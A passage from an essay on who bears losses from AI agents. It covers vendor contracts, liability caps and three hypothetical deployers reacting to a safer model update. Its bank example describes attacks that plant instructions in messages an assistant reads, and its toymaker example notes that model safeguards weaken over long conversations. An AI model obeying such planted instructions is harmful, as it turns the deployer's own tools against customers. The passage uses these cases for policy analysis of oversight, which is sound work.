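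### What contracts leave with the deployer

Contracts determine how companies in the supply chain divide a loss among themselves. Many deployers buy an agent from a vendor that has built it on another company's model. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, such vendors refuse commitments in negotiations on the grounds that they don't own the model, they buy access on standard terms they can't change, and they may learn of an update only when everyone else does. If the vendor disclaims all responsibility for the model, the customer bears the entire risk.

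The commentary compares this to the early days of cloud computing, when software vendors argued that they could not be held responsible for their cloud supplier's failures. Customers objected that the vendor had chosen the supplier. Over time vendors accepted more responsibility and protected themselves with backup systems, insurance or higher prices. The comparison is weaker for AI because a cloud failure mostly affected availability and security, whereas a model update can change the decisions the customer is paying for. For example, an agent that issues credits to unhappy customers could stay online after an update but give out much more credit.

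Even a provider that accepts liability may limit it. Suppose the kitchenware shop pays £600 a year for its model, and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees. Ten wrongful refunds of £400 each would cost the shop £4,000. If the provider were wholly at fault and paid the maximum, the shop would still bear £3,400, or 85% of the loss.

Disclaimers and liability caps may be unfair to the deployer, but they work against displacement where its money is at stake, because they give it a strong reason to keep its own protections. They don't protect people harmed by the product, who haven't signed the contract and can recover their losses only through law or the deployer's goodwill.

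Practitioners seem to expect the deployer to pay. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 advises companies to negotiate when a vendor seeks protection from liability, and expects a company to bear some liability if data it collected leaks. He adds that he is not a lawyer, and the article gives no evidence that companies that expect to be liable take more care.

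A contract can also set a minimum and supply information. The Mondaq commentary suggests that the contract should list the systems an agent may use, the transactions it may complete and the points at which a person must approve or take over. The contract should also say who maintains each of these limits. The vendor could promise prompt notice of model changes, and the customer could keep the right to reduce the agent's authority until the customer has approved the new version. These terms would impose duties similar to those in the AI Act, but a customer needs bargaining power to get them and some safety capacity to know to ask for them.

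### A bank, a toymaker and a one-person app

Three hypothetical deployers show how the conditions combine. All of them rent the same model. Its provider announces a new version that is much better at resisting manipulation and avoiding harmful replies, but doesn't publish a list of what it still gets wrong.

| | Bank | Toymaker | One-person app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Assistant that can make small payments | Talking toy for young children | Helps tenants answer letters from landlords |
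| Own protections | Screen for planted instructions, payment limit, staff review, regular tests | One filter | None |
| Who bears most of the loss | The bank | The child | The tenant |
| Freedom to cut back | Little | Wide | Wide, but nothing to cut |
| Predicted change in effort | Small fall | Large fall | None at first |
| Predicted change in risk | Falls | Could rise | Falls |

The bank faces 1,000 attempts a year to plant instructions in messages that its assistant reads. The old model followed the planted instructions in 100 cases and the bank's screen caught half of those, so 50 attempts succeeded. The new model follows them in only 10. The bank may reasonably drop the screen, in which case 10 attempts succeed instead of 5, but its customers are still safer than when 50 did. Its safety effort falls only a little, because it is likely to keep the payment limit and the staff review, which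 also guard against stolen passwords and ordinary mistakes, and to keep testing, which its supervisor expects.

The prediction could fail if the bank gives the assistant more power. With a limit of £200 per payment, 50 successful attacks cost at most £10,000 a year. If the bank is so pleased with the new model that it raises the limit to £2,000, 10 successful attacks could cost £20,000, even though the bank's safety staff do as much work as before. A supervisor who checked only the staff's budget and procedures, or only the model, would miss the change.

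At the toymaker, the outcome depends on what its staff test. Suppose that without a filter the old model would have had 50 harmful conversations a month with children, 20 short and 30 long. The filter stopped 80% of each, leaving 4 short and 6 long. Without a filter, the new model would have 2 short harmful conversations and 25 long ones, because its safeguards still weaken as a conversation goes on.

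An employee who tries the toy for five minutes at a time would find that the new model prevents 90% of harmful conversations, compared with the filter's 80%. The toymaker drops the filter and the monthly total rises from 10 to 27, whereas keeping it would have reduced the total to about 5. The company has a financial motive, nobody stops it, and it bears little of the harm unless a consumer group tests the toy, as happened to FoloToy. If the provider had published results for long conversations, an honest but hurried toymaker would probably have kept the filter. One that didn't care would have needed a rule, such as a requirement for independent tests of hour-long conversations before sale.

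The developer of the tenants' app wrote a page of instructions and added no other safeguards. Her app gave 20 seriously wrong answers a month with the old model and gives 4 with the new one. She has no other safeguards to cut, so her users get the whole benefit. If the better answers attract five times as many users, the monthly total returns to 20, but each user faces a fifth of the old risk.

What she does as the business grows is harder to predict. With the old model, complaints might have persuaded her to pay a housing lawyer to review a sample of answers each month. With the new one, she gets fewer complaints per user and may never hire the lawyer, even though the app now gives legal help to thousands of people. The provider can see her traffic grow and could require a basic test once the app passes a certain size. This would set a minimum for her safety work when she can first afford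 it, without burdening people who build small apps over a weekend.
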